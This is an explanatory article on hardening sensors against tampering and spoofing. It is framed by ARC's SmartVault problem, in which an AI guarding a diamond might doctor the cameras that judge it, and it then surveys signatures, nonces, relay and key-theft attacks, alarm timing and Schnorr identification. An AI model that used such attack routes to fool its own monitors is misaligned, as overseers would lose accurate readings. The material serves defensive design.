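# Protecting sensors against tampering and spoofing with cryptographic tags, tamper-responsive hardware and timed identity checks

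## The falsified monitor and the proposal to harden it

Tamper-resistant sensing means building monitors whose readings the monitored party cannot easily falsify. Electricity meters, the tachographs that log a lorry driver's hours and the cameras that nuclear inspectors leave in a plant all need it, because each sits on the premises of someone who may want a wrong reading. That person could tamper with the sensor or spoof it. Tampering means altering a sensor or its surroundings so that the readings stop tracking what they should. Spoofing means feeding the sensor, or whoever receives its data, a false signal that passes as genuine.

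The usual defences work together. A sensor proves its identity with a secret key, its casing destroys the key if somebody opens it, and timed questions help detect answers that come from the wrong place. Attackers have found ways around all of these, so designers try to make faking a sensor slow and hard to do without being detected, rather than impossible. AI safety researchers face a harder version of this problem because the system being monitored may be an AI that understands the sensor better than the people relying on it do.

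### The SmartVault

The best-known statement of that harder problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. It describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but the actuators are too numerous and intricate for them to operate, so they have an AI do it.

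The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge from predicted footage whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure looks for the action sequences that score best.

This loop refers only to pictures of the diamond, not to the diamond itself. A plan can end with a diamond on camera by stopping the robber, by letting the robber leave and putting a fake on the pedestal, or by interfering with the camera. If the human judges cannot tell these endings apart, the plans get the same score, and the search may settle on any of them, even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone.

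An obvious remedy is to add more cameras, some of them watching the others. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they don't rely on them. The sensors might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and the researchers dislike a situation in which the owners must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. They prefer to work on the AI's knowledge. If the predictor correctly foresees what a doctored camera will show, its computation probably represents the fact that the camera was doctored, and a good enough training method might get the AI to report it. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Hardening the sensor instead tries to remove easy fakes from the plans that the search can find, without addressing the AI's knowledge.

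### A chip that signs a sign of life

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for training strategies that could withstand its existing counterexamples. In a comment on ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, Itamar Curiel, a self-described newcomer, suggested improving the sensor. A small chip on the diamond would constantly send a cryptographically signed and timestamped signal, and the AI's task would be to keep that signal going. Ideally, the AI could do so only by keeping the diamond safe in the vault.

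After another commenter replied that a thief can detach the chip, Curiel extended the idea. Chips could cover the diamond on all sides. A chip could be so fragile that the vibrations of a diamond cutter would break it. Others could keep confirming that the pedestal bears exactly the right weight, that the temperature is normal, or that no object has come within 10 centimetres of the diamond. With enough engineering effort, he thought, a successful deception would have "improbably low odds". (A further reply objected that a chip nobody can tamper with assumes the conclusion.)

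A thief can fool an ordinary camera with one convincing picture left in place. With Curiel's chip, a missing signal raises an alarm, so the thief must keep producing valid signals for as long as the theft is to stay hidden. The thread does not discuss the risk of false alarms. A chip fragile enough to break when someone cuts into it will sometimes break when a cleaner knocks it by accident, and guards who have seen several false alarms respond more slowly to the next one.

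The proposal leaves open who holds which key, whose clock supplies the timestamp, and exactly what the chip signs. Whether it would work depends on those details.

### Keys, signatures and freshness

In any such scheme, the prover is the device that must show it is genuine, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The prover has a secret key, a long random number, that an impostor lacks. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so guessing is hopeless and an attacker has to steal the key or find a way around it.

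In the simplest arrangement, the chip and the verifier hold the same secret key. The chip computes a short code from the key and its message, and the verifier repeats the computation and compares the results. This is fast and needs little computing power, but anyone who breaks into the verifier's computer can forge messages from the chip.

Public-key cryptography avoids that by using two mathematically linked numbers. The chip keeps the secret key *sk* to itself, while the public key *pk* can go to anyone. A digital signature scheme then consists of two operations:

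- Sign(*sk*, *m*) takes the secret key and a message *m*, and produces a signature *s*.
- Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns yes or no.

Change one digit of the message and verification fails. Without *sk*, nobody has a practical way to compute a signature that passes for a new message. (Usually the signer first runs the message through a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint.)

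A valid signature shows that some device with access to the secret key processed exactly these bytes at some time, but not when it did so or whether the bytes describe the room correctly.

Timing matters because of replay attacks. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a replay attack as capturing authentication data in transit and sending it again later to produce an unauthorised effect. In the vault, a thief records a day's signals, destroys the chip and broadcasts the recording. The recorded signatures are all valid because the genuine chip made them.

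Curiel's timestamp is one answer: the chip puts the current time inside the signed message, and the verifier rejects anything stale. Messages travel only from chip to verifier, which keeps the hardware simple. But the method depends on the chip's clock, and a thief who can set that clock forward could collect an hour of signals dated in the future and then have an hour in which to work. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) points out that software normally fills in a timestamp by reading the local clock, which alone proves nothing. Including information that nobody could have guessed before a certain moment shows that the data is no older than that, as when kidnappers photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper.

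A verifier can supply its own newspaper. It sends the chip a nonce, which NIST defines as a time-varying value with an acceptably small chance of repeating. The exchange, known as challenge-response, runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random nonce *N*, sends it to the chip and notes the time *t*₀.
2. The chip signs *N* together with its current reading and returns the result.
3. The verifier notes the arrival time *t*₁, checks the signature, and checks that the reply contains *N* and no other value.

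If everything matches, the chip made the signature between *t*₀ and *t*₁, and the verifier can establish this using only its own clock. An old recording fails because it contains the wrong nonce.

NIST's definition also allows a sequence number as a nonce, as long as no challenge repeats while the key stays the same. That is too weak for a sensor on hostile ground, because a thief with an hour's access to the chip could feed it the next thousand sequence numbers and store the answers. The challenge must therefore also be unpredictable. Even then, the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. If the chip's software has kept an old reading in memory, it will sign that reading with the new nonce.

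A relay attack gets past all of this without breaking any of it. Suppose the thief carries the diamond, chip still attached, to a van outside and leaves a small radio on the pedestal. When the verifier sends *N*, the radio forwards it to the van, the genuine chip signs it, and the radio sends the answer back. The signature is valid and the nonce is fresh, so the only sign of the fraud is the delay. If the van is 150 metres away, the detour adds at least a microsecond to the round trip, but a small chip typically takes milliseconds to compute a signature, so a verifier with an ordinary stopwatch would miss the difference.

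The whole design is meant to make every way of producing a fake take longer than the time before a check fails or the true answer arrives. A designer has to calculate that time for each attack.

### From the diamond to the verifier

One commenter in the Alignment Research Center thread traced the camera's reading from the diamond to the viewer's belief. The diamond is in place, photons bounce off it, they cross the room, reach the camera and trigger its electronics, and a person interprets the signal correctly and comes to believe that the diamond is safe. Normally all of these statements are true together, so nobody has reason to distinguish them. A successful fake makes the later ones true while an earlier one is false. With a signing chip, the reading passes from the object to a sensing element, through electronics to the key, and then over a channel to the verifier.

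An attacker can also act on the object itself, replacing the diamond with something that resembles it in whatever respects the sensors measure. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the SmartVault report, contains a toy example. In a grid world with pushable rocks, two cameras detect the colour of whatever is in front of them and a pressure plate measures the weight on it. If the attacker pushes diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight onto the plate, all three sensors give their usual readings even though the diamond is gone. Signing the readings would not help, because they are accurate.

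The sensing element is the part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical one, such as the pixels of a camera or the load cell of a scale. An attacker can leave the monitored object alone and change the sensor's surroundings instead, for example by putting a photograph in front of the lens or a heater beside the thermometer. The attacker needs no key and doesn't have to open the casing. Curiel's extra chips make this attack harder, since a photograph in front of the camera doesn't change the scale's reading. But each new chip adds another sensing element with the same weakness, and an attacker who can build one good replica may be able to falsify the readings of several at once.

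A reading travels from the sensing element to the signing hardware as an ordinary number with no signature. Anyone who can attach a wire along the way, or alter the software, can swap the number and make the chip sign the false one with its genuine key. Inspection can miss this. Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The attacker bases a plan on number 9, while the observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and concludes that nothing happened. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (*Nature Electronics*, 2026) describes a way to shorten the unsigned path. A single device contains the sensor, a unit that continuously hashes the recorded data and a unit that signs the hashes, and it uploads the signed hashes to a public repository. This gives an attacker much less wiring to tamper with, but the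 device will still sign a recording of a staged scene.

Theft of the key is the worst case for the verifier. An attacker who copies it no longer needs the chip and can sign any reading, from anywhere, for as long as the verifier trusts that key. The false messages are mathematically indistinguishable from true ones. The attacker may get the key by opening the chip and reading its memory, or deduce it from outside by measuring how much power the chip draws while it computes.

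An attacker without the key cannot change a message on the channel unnoticed, but can block, delay, replay or relay it. Blocking is less useful against Curiel's chip because silence raises the alarm, but it may still work for a patient thief who triggers alarms night after night until the guards stop coming.

The last target is the verifier's own equipment. An attacker who can replace the verifier's public key can sign everything with their own key, so the public key must be protected from substitution even though it need not be secret. A cruder attack is to alter the program so that it displays "valid" for any input. In its contest rules, ARC asks entrants to allow for an extreme version, in which the camera and actuators are completely cut off from the world and replaced by a convincing simulation.

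A designer has five main measures against these attacks. The four already described are proving identity, erasing the key, attaching the chip firmly, and timing the reply. The fifth is a physical challenge, in which the verifier changes something in the room and checks for the right reaction. A commenter in the contest thread proposed switching on a light at the side of the room as the camera takes its picture, then comparing the reflections with a picture of the genuine diamond under the same light. A photograph hung in front of the lens would not reflect the light the way the diamond does.

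| Measure | Attack it answers | Attack it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proof: the chip signs a fresh, unpredictable nonce | A counterfeit chip; altered or replayed messages | Relay to the genuine chip; a genuine chip signing a false scene |
| Key erasure: the chip destroys its key when someone opens it | Opening the casing to copy the key or reach the wiring | Reading the key from outside; falsifying the surroundings |
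| Attachment: removing the chip breaks it | Leaving the chip behind and taking the diamond | Taking diamond and chip away together |
| Reply timing: the verifier rejects late answers | Relay from a distance; a simulated answer that takes too long to compute | A fake close by that holds the key and answers in time |
| Physical challenge: the verifier changes the scene unpredictably | Photographs, recordings and crude substitutes | A replica or a fast simulation that reacts as the original would |

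The measures depend on one another. A quick reply shows only that something is nearby, unless the reply also proves which device sent it. That proof is only as reliable as the protection of the key. An attacker will look for the easiest point of entry along the whole route, so a strong signature adds little if the chip can be pried off by hand. None of the measures in the table protects the verifier's own computer, so it has to be kept where the watched party cannot reach it.

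## Working out how much time an attacker has

Since the 1970s, engineers who protect nuclear sites have had a method for checking whether an alarm comes early enough to be useful. They compare the time the attacker still needs when the alarm goes off with the time the guards need to arrive. The same comparison works for a sensor in a vault, once the designer has decided what the attacker must finish and what counts as a response.

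### The rule of timely detection

Much of the method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also trains people to protect nuclear plants. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) gives the central rule that the response time must be shorter than the time the attacker still needs after the first detection. A detection that meets this condition is called timely. The critical detection point is the last point on the attacker's route where detection is timely. If the guards first learn of a theft from an alarm beyond this point, they will arrive too late to stop it.

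The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) measures response time from when a sensor triggers, so the minutes an operator spends checking the alarm count as response time. The check is also part of detection, so if a sensor triggers on 95% of intrusions and the operator believes 60% of those alarms, the site detects only 57% of intrusions.

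Guards can use only the delay that comes after the first detection. If a door takes two hours to drill but its sensor triggers only when the door swings open, those two hours give the guards no time to respond. Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, draws the same principle from a textbook by the security engineer Mary Lynn Garcia: barriers without sensors are not effective.

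An attacker may pass several points where a timely detection is possible, and one detection is enough. If there are *K* such points, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of detection at point *i*, the chance of at least one timely detection is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ), with one factor for each of the *K* points.

The IAEA calls this the probability of interruption. (It multiplies the result by the probability that the guards, having arrived in time, actually defeat the attacker.)

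### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants to feed false pictures to the people watching the vault. Forcing the outer door takes 5 minutes, opening the sensor's housing takes 20, and wiring in the false feed takes 10. An alarm may go off at the start of each step, and the guards take 15 minutes to respond.

| Step | Chance of detection at its start | Minutes of work left if the housing takes 20 | Minutes of work left if the housing takes 5 |
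|---|---|---|---|
| Force the door | 0.5 | 35 | 20 |
| Open the housing | 0.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Wire in the false feed | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

With the slow housing, the door and housing alarms both leave the guards enough time. The wiring alarm is the most reliable, but it triggers when the attacker has only 10 minutes of work left, which is too late for the guards. The chance that the door or housing alarm detects the attacker in time is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90.

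Now suppose the attacker has learned to open the housing in 5 minutes. The housing alarm is as sensitive as before, but once it goes off, the attacker needs only 15 more minutes to finish, and the guards need 15 minutes to respond. The IAEA requires the response time to be strictly less than the attacker's remaining time, so this detection is too late. Only the door alarm still counts, and the chance of detecting the attacker in time falls to 0.50. An older US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, requires only that the total delay equal the guards' response time, so a designer who followed it would still count the housing alarm. The design needs more margin so that its safety doesn't depend on which handbook the designer uses.

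The multiplication assumes that the alarms fail independently. If they all share a cable, an attacker who cuts it at the start reduces the chance to zero, unless the cut itself raises an alarm.

Nor do real attackers and guards keep to exact times. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented a way of handling this that was simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, sets out its mathematics. The attacker's remaining time and the guards' response time both vary around an average, following the normal distribution. Let *μ* be the average remaining time minus the average response time, and *σ* the standard deviation of that difference. The chance that the guards arrive first is then approximately

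e^(1.7*μ*/*σ*) / (1 + e^(1.7*μ*/*σ*)).

When the averages are equal, *μ* is zero and the guards have an even chance. If the times vary only a little, guards alerted by the door alarm will almost certainly interrupt the fast attacker in the example, while guards alerted by the housing alarm have a 50% chance. The probability of interruption is therefore about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.70, between the two answers the strict rule gives on either side of the boundary.

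In Sasser's example, an intruder heads for a vital component inside a nuclear facility. An outdoor camera has a 0.3 chance of detecting the intruder, and the alarm on the exterior door has a 0.97 chance. After the door alarm, the intruder needs an average of 3.6 minutes and the guards need 4, so if only the door alarm detects the intruder, the guards arrive an average of 24 seconds too late. The probability of interruption is 0.352. Cutting the response time by one minute raises it to about 0.87, whereas improving the camera's chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.8 raises it only to 0.751.

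The delay estimate is the weak point of all such calculations. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US Defense Department design document, allows 1 to 2 minutes for breaching an outer door or wall and 2 to 4 for a hardened interior door, then gives a nominal total of 8 minutes 39 seconds for its example. The combined delay from those two barriers alone could vary by three minutes. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories say the traditional method adds up the time for each task with little regard for uncertainty or for attackers becoming less efficient over a long series of tasks.

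### When a late alarm still helps

Unlike a thief, who has finished once the diamond leaves the building, someone who falsifies a reading succeeds only when somebody relies on it, so more of the alarms are useful. The wiring alarm comes too late for the guards to prevent the tampering, but the fake still fails if the owners hear the alarm before they act on the pictures. Counting all three alarms, the chance that the owners learn of the tampering is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.99, however quickly the attacker opens the housing.

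How much this helps depends on how soon the monitor acts on the readings. An electricity company that reads a meter once a month may have weeks to discard a bad figure, while a guard who acts on live video has seconds. The designer therefore needs two calculations, one for stopping the attacker and one for warning whoever uses the readings.

### Four different clocks

Physical protection engineers mostly measure an attacker's time in minutes. A sensor that answers cryptographic challenges has other deadlines too, and the longest period in the table is roughly 10¹⁶ times the shortest.

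| Period | Scale | What the attacker must do in it |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | Nanoseconds, with specialised hardware | Relay the challenge or simulate the answer |
| Between challenges | Seconds | Disconnect the sensor and get a valid answer flowing again |
| Response | Minutes | Finish the theft or tampering before somebody arrives |
| Preparation | Months, with no fixed end | Learn how the device works and practise attacking it |

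A defence that works on one of these time scales may do nothing on another. A reply deadline measured in nanoseconds doesn't hinder an attacker who spends 20 minutes drilling at the genuine chip, and a casing that can resist the drill for that long has no effect on a relay attack.

### Missed replies

Suppose the verifier challenges the chip every 10 seconds and raises an alarm at the third missed reply in a row. If an attacker disconnects the chip just after it replies at time zero, the challenges at 10, 20 and 30 seconds go unanswered, and the alarm sounds at about 30 seconds. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has that long to reconnect the chip or install a substitute that has its key. An attacker who only wants to grab the diamond can ignore the alarm, and has the 30 seconds plus the guards' response time.

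Waiting for three misses gives the attacker time but spares the guards many pointless trips. Suppose 1% of replies go missing for innocent reasons, independently of one another. At 8,640 challenges a day, an alarm on every miss would sound about 86 times daily. An alarm on two misses in a row would sound nearly once a day, and an alarm on three in a row about once every four months. Losses on real radio links tend to come in bursts, so false alarms from consecutive misses would be more frequent than this. Challenging the chip every second would cut the attacker's time from 30 seconds to 3, but on the same assumptions it would produce a false alarm about every 12 days.

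An attacker can also evade the three-in-a-row rule by reconnecting the chip for every third challenge, which repeatedly keeps it offline for almost 30 seconds without setting off the alarm. The verifier should therefore also count misses over a longer period. Without an attack, the link in this example loses about 4 replies an hour, while this attack would cause 240 misses an hour.

Regular challenges create another opening, because the attacker knows when the next one is due and can do nine seconds of work between two challenges without missing either. If the challenges came at random times, still averaging one every 10 seconds, the attacker could not rely on getting that gap, because the chance of nine seconds passing without a challenge would be e^(−0.9), or about 0.41.

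### What to do about silence

A sensor may stop reporting because of theft, jamming, a cut cable or a flat battery, and the verifier usually can't determine which, so it should treat the state of the vault as unknown. The worst choice is to leave the last good reading on the screen, since this has the same effect as a replay attack.

Good engineering can rule out some innocent explanations. The IAEA recommends backup power that takes over immediately when the mains fail, and line supervision, which monitors a cable and raises an alarm if it is cut, shorted or bypassed. It also suggests a second communication path, preferably of a different kind, so that an attacker has to defeat both. It discourages wireless links where security matters most, partly because an adversary can jam them. This is a problem for a chip attached to a diamond, which has to use radio unless its owner runs a wire to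 it.

Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when the sensor stops reporting. When a security fence is under repair, the IAEA suggests putting a guard post beside it. A vault sensor that stops reporting needs a similar substitute, such as a person standing by the pedestal. If the watched party can continue its normal activity during an outage, it has an incentive to cause outages. The owner can remove that incentive by making the activity stop whenever the monitor stops, but then anyone with a jammer can shut the site down. Which risk is worse depends on what the site does.

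Even if a sensor's signal returns, an attacker may have altered its software during the gap and then reconnected the genuine chip, whose signatures will be valid. Until someone inspects the device, its new readings deserve less trust than those from before the gap. An inspector who finds nothing wrong should still record the outage. A series of short, unexplained outages may be an attacker practicing for a longer one.

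### Preparation on a purchased copy

The alarms and deadlines do not apply while the attacker practises at home. Someone who can buy the same model of sensor can open it, and buy another if they ruin it. Meanwhile, the chip in the vault keeps answering its challenges, so the guards have no reason to respond.

Sasser notes that what an attacker does before reaching the first detection device does not affect the calculated probability of interruption. This is true as long as the other numbers in the calculation stay the same, but attackers practice to change them. An attacker who has already opened ten identical housings may well need 5 minutes instead of 20.

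*Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, shows how accessible such practice can be. Manufacturers gave Anderson's university team samples of their competitors' products to break. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune attacked a hardware security module, a hardened computer that stores and uses secret keys. They found a flaw by searching a software emulator from the manufacturer's development kit, so they didn't need access to a customer's machine for this step. After confirming the flaw on a real module, they wrote code that could install their own firmware and extract all the secrets.

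An attacker can also prepare on the target itself, over several visits. The same chapter describes the maintenance engineer as the difficult opponent, because an engineer could disable a module's tamper sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Each visit looks routine, and months may pass between them. If disabling the sensors raises no alarm, no response begins. The IAEA warns of a similar risk from cyberattacks, in which an intruder may compromise the alarm network long before the physical attack.

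An attacker can learn a method from a copy, but not the target's secret key, provided the manufacturer gave each device its own. The attacker therefore still has some work to do on the day of the attack, and the designer should build the delay into that work, preferably into tasks that practice speeds up least. Cutting through a thick plate of hard metal takes nearly as long on the tenth attempt as on the third. Finding the right place to cut may take weeks, but anyone who has already found it on a copy can go straight there.

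Layers of different defences leave an attacker less certain about the system and require more extensive preparation, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010). But they don't limit how long the attacker can spend preparing. To impose a limit, the owner would have to replace the design, or change hidden details of it, before an attacker could finish studying the old version. That is expensive, and nobody knows how often to do it, especially if AI systems come to do in days what now takes a skilled team months.

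### How testers rate delay

To estimate how long a safe will delay an attacker, safe makers have professionals try to break into it. UL, a US testing company, sets the rules in its *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (UL 687). The classes in UL (2009) run from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6. The letters describe the attack (TL for tools, TRTL for torches and tools, TXTL for explosives as well), and the number gives its length in minutes. Testers attack only the door and front face unless the class has the suffix X6, in which case they attack the door and the body.

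The minutes in a safe's rating are net working time. According to the retailer Dean Safe, the clock runs only while a tool is attacking the safe, and stops if the testers have to replace a broken drill bit. A burglar has to change bits while the guards are on their way, so a safe rated for 15 minutes usually gives the guards more than 15 minutes to arrive.

In other ways, the rated time may overstate how long an attacker would need, because it holds only for attackers who resemble the testers. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the TL-30 test as an attack by two people with a fixed list of tools. The rating gives no assurance against a third person or a cutting torch. The rated time also depends on what counts as "open". According to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, a safe fails the test for a lower rating, RSC Level II, if the testers bypass the lock or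 make an opening of six square inches. A burglar needs a hole that size to get a hand in, but an attacker could touch a probe to a wire inside a sensor through a far smaller one, so the safe's rating is a poor guide to how long the sensor's secrets would last.

For smart cards and similar devices, the usual scheme is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Evaluators look for attacks and award points to each under five headings:

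- how much time it takes;
- how much expertise it requires;
- how much the attacker must know about the design;
- how much access to the device the attacker needs, including the number of samples;
- what equipment it requires.

The total measures the attack potential, roughly how capable and well supplied an attacker has to be. A product meets a level if no attack within that level's range of points succeeds. Time alone is an incomplete measure because an attacker can often save time by spending money on equipment or obtaining the design documents.

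For smart cards, evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. But the final score adds the two together, so an attack that is very hard to find and easy to repeat can earn the same total as one that is moderately hard in both. The owner of a vault should ask for the separate scores, because an attacker can find the attack in a workshop on a purchased copy of the sensor and only has to repeat it in the minutes before the guards arrive. With thousands of identical sensors in use, the effort of repetition matters even more, because the attacker has to find the method only once.

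Any score also reflects what attackers could do when the evaluation was done. In 1991 IBM divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and designed its products to resist particular groups. *Tamper Resistance* calls this division somewhat dated, since clever outsiders now rent equipment that only funded organisations once had. A laboratory's estimate from ten years ago may therefore be far too high even if the device has not changed.

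A designer can allow for this by repeating the timing calculation with the rated delay cut to a half, a quarter and a tenth. In the vault example, these cuts would reduce the chance of timely detection much less if the outer door had a better alarm. If the alarm's chance of detecting the attacker were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the chance of timely detection would be at least 0.90, even against an attacker who could open the housing in a minute.

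## Giving a sensor an identity it can prove

A sensor's own secret key protects the owner only if the verifier knows which public key belongs to which device. The owner has to confirm this match before the sensor goes into the vault, because later checks will not reveal a mistake.

### From enrolment to revocation

Enrolment ties a public key to a particular device. Ideally, the chip generates its secret key from its own source of randomness, and the key never leaves the chip. If a factory computer generates the keys and loads them into the chips, anyone who copies that computer's files can impersonate all of those sensors.

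The chip releases only its public key, and a trusted party must then confirm that the key belongs to the chip. *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1991) describes an arrangement that engineers still broadly follow. A trusted office checks the applicant's identity, then signs a statement that pairs an identification number with the public key. The office is now called a certification authority, and the statement a certificate. A verifier can either look up the pair in a public file or check the authority's signature offline.

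Before registering a sensor's public key, the authority should make the sensor prove that it holds the matching secret key. Otherwise a dishonest operator could register the same public key again under another name and pass off the sensor's readings as coming from a different room. *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017) requires such a proof to contain data, such as the authority's name and the expiry date, that link it to one registration.

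A laptop that holds a secret key would also pass this check. To guard against this, the owner can enrol devices in a room that the watched party cannot enter. The owner can also ask for an attestation, in which the chip uses a key installed by its manufacturer to sign a statement that it generated the new key internally. Attestation is more convenient, but the owner depends on the manufacturer to keep its own keys safe.

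Two chips can also get a matching secret during manufacture. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a structure whose random manufacturing variations act as a fingerprint that is hard to copy. Silicon Semiconductor's *Chip processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* describes a pair of chips from MIT whose fingerprints matched with more than 98% reliability. One chip could go into the sensor and the other to the verifier, and the factory would not need a list of keys. But as with any shared key, the verifier's chip needs as much protection as the sensor's.

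Once the sensor is in service, the verifier sends it challenges, checks the answers and confirms that its certificate is still valid. The owner may have revoked the key, meaning withdrawn trust in it, because of a damaged casing, an unexplained outage or the end of the device's working life. The authority usually publishes a list of revoked keys. A verifier that only checks certificates offline will go on accepting a stolen key until the certificate expires, and one that downloads the list once a day may accept it for up to 24 hours after the owner reports the theft. An attacker can extend that time by blocking the download, so the verifier should treat an outdated list like a missed reply. The watched party must not be able to revoke a key on its own, since it could then switch off the monitor by reporting a theft.

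Past readings are harder to deal with. Suppose a key leaks on Tuesday and the owner finds out on Friday. Monday's readings are genuine, but anyone who has the key can now sign false readings and date them Monday. To tell them apart, the owner needs independent evidence of which readings existed before the key leaked.

### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

When a sensor signs a nonce, the verifier can keep the signature and show it to others. An alternative is zero-knowledge identification, in which the sensor proves that it holds a secret without revealing anything the verifier could use to impersonate it.

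Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a practical scheme in 1986. In its simplest form, the sensor's secret is a number *x*, and its public key is the remainder when *x*² is divided by a number too large for anyone else to factor. In each round, the sensor picks a random number *r* and sends *r*². The verifier then tosses a coin. The sensor must send *r* on heads or *r* times *x* on tails, and the verifier squares the answer to check it. An impostor can prepare for only one of the two outcomes, so the chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

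Schnorr's protocol needs only one round because the verifier picks its challenge from a huge range instead of tossing a coin. The protocol uses three public numbers. In this small example, they are the primes *p* = 23 and *q* = 11 and the base *g* = 2. We replace each power of *g* with its remainder after division by 23, written mod 23. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced mod 11.

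The sensor's secret is *x* = 7. Its public key is *y* = *g*ˣ = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. Going from 7 to 13 is easy, while going back means finding which power of 2 leaves 13. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and for well-chosen large numbers nobody knows a practical way to solve it with an ordinary computer. An identification then runs as follows:

1. The sensor picks a random *r* = 5 and sends the commitment *u* = 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
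2. The verifier sends a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. The sensor answers *s* = *r* + *cx* = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4 mod 11.
4. The verifier checks that *g*ˢ equals *u* × *y*ᶜ mod 23. The left side is 2⁴ = 16. On the right, 13³ leaves 12, and 9 × 12 = 108 leaves 16.

(Texts place the signs differently. Security Protocols Open Repository's *Schnorr's Protocol* adds the two terms of the answer as above, while Schnorr puts a minus sign in the public key and Hao puts one in the answer.)

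Completeness, one of three properties that together make the protocol useful, means that a sensor with the right secret always passes. This holds because *g*ˢ = *g*^(*r* + *cx*) = *g*ʳ × (*g*ˣ)ᶜ, which is *u* × *y*ᶜ.

Soundness means that an impostor without the secret almost never passes. The impostor can guess the challenge in advance and work backwards. Someone who expects a 3 can choose the answer 2 and then calculate the commitment that fits, which is 8. If the verifier does send 3, both sides of the check equal 4 and the impostor gets in. If the verifier sends any other challenge, the impostor is stuck. Being able to answer two different challenges, *c* and *c*′, for the same commitment would be enough to calculate the secret, because

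*x* = (*s* − *s*′) / (*c* − *c*′) mod *q*.

With only 11 possible challenges, a guess succeeds one time in 11, so a real system needs a far larger range. If the challenge has *t* bits, the chance is 2⁻ᵗ. Schnorr proved that any method that succeeds more than twice as often could also be used to calculate the discrete logarithm. He considered 40 bits enough for identification when the prover has to reply within a few seconds. At one challenge every 10 seconds, an impostor would then need about 350,000 years on average to guess correctly. The other numbers must also be large, since anyone can find the secret 7 by trying all 11 exponents. Schnorr suggested a *p* of at least 256 bits, but Hao gives 2,048 to 3,072 bits as typical.

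The third property is honest-verifier zero knowledge. If the verifier picks its challenges at random, a recording of the session contains only what an outsider could have made up. The impostor's record of 8, 3 and 2 passes the check just as well as the genuine record of 9, 3 and 4, and the impostor made it without knowing the secret. Anyone can produce as many such records as they like by starting from random challenges and answers, and these records have the same statistics as real ones.

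The scheme is secure only if the sensor picks a fresh *r* each time. Suppose the sensor commits to 9 again and the verifier sends 8. The answer is 5 + 8 × 7 = 61, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. An eavesdropper who has both sessions can subtract one answer from the other and find that 5*x* leaves a remainder of 2. Only *x* = 7 fits, since 35 = 3 × 11 + 2. Hao notes that the same subtraction reveals the key even when *r* changes, if the attacker knows the difference between the two values. A thief who can cut a chip's power and make its random number generator restart from the same state may therefore get the key without opening the casing.

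### When a signed nonce is enough

A small change called the Fiat–Shamir transformation turns this protocol into a signature scheme. The sensor computes the challenge itself by hashing its commitment together with the message. It cannot control the hash output, so the hash can replace a challenge from an honest verifier. If the message contains the verifier's nonce, the result is an ordinary signed nonce, which the verifier can show to anyone.

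The two methods therefore require similar arithmetic. In Schnorr's protocol, the chip can do the slow part, calculating *u*, while it is idle, and the answer then takes little more than one short multiplication. Girault, Poupard and Stern (2006) proposed a related scheme for cheap smart cards that also minimizes calculation during the exchange. But zero-knowledge identification takes three messages instead of two, and the chip must remember *r* between the first and the third and then never use it again. *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a draft specification for protocols of this family, requires fresh randomness and single-use memory for the same reason.

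That burden can be worth accepting when a sensor's verifiers distrust each other, as when a plant's operator and a foreign inspectorate both check the same device. Ordinary signatures already stop either of them from impersonating the sensor, but a chip that signs any nonce it receives may be tricked into signing a false reading, because the "nonce" could be that reading's hash. The usual, simple remedy is for the chip to add a fixed label to everything it signs, so that nobody can mistake an answer to a challenge for a reading.

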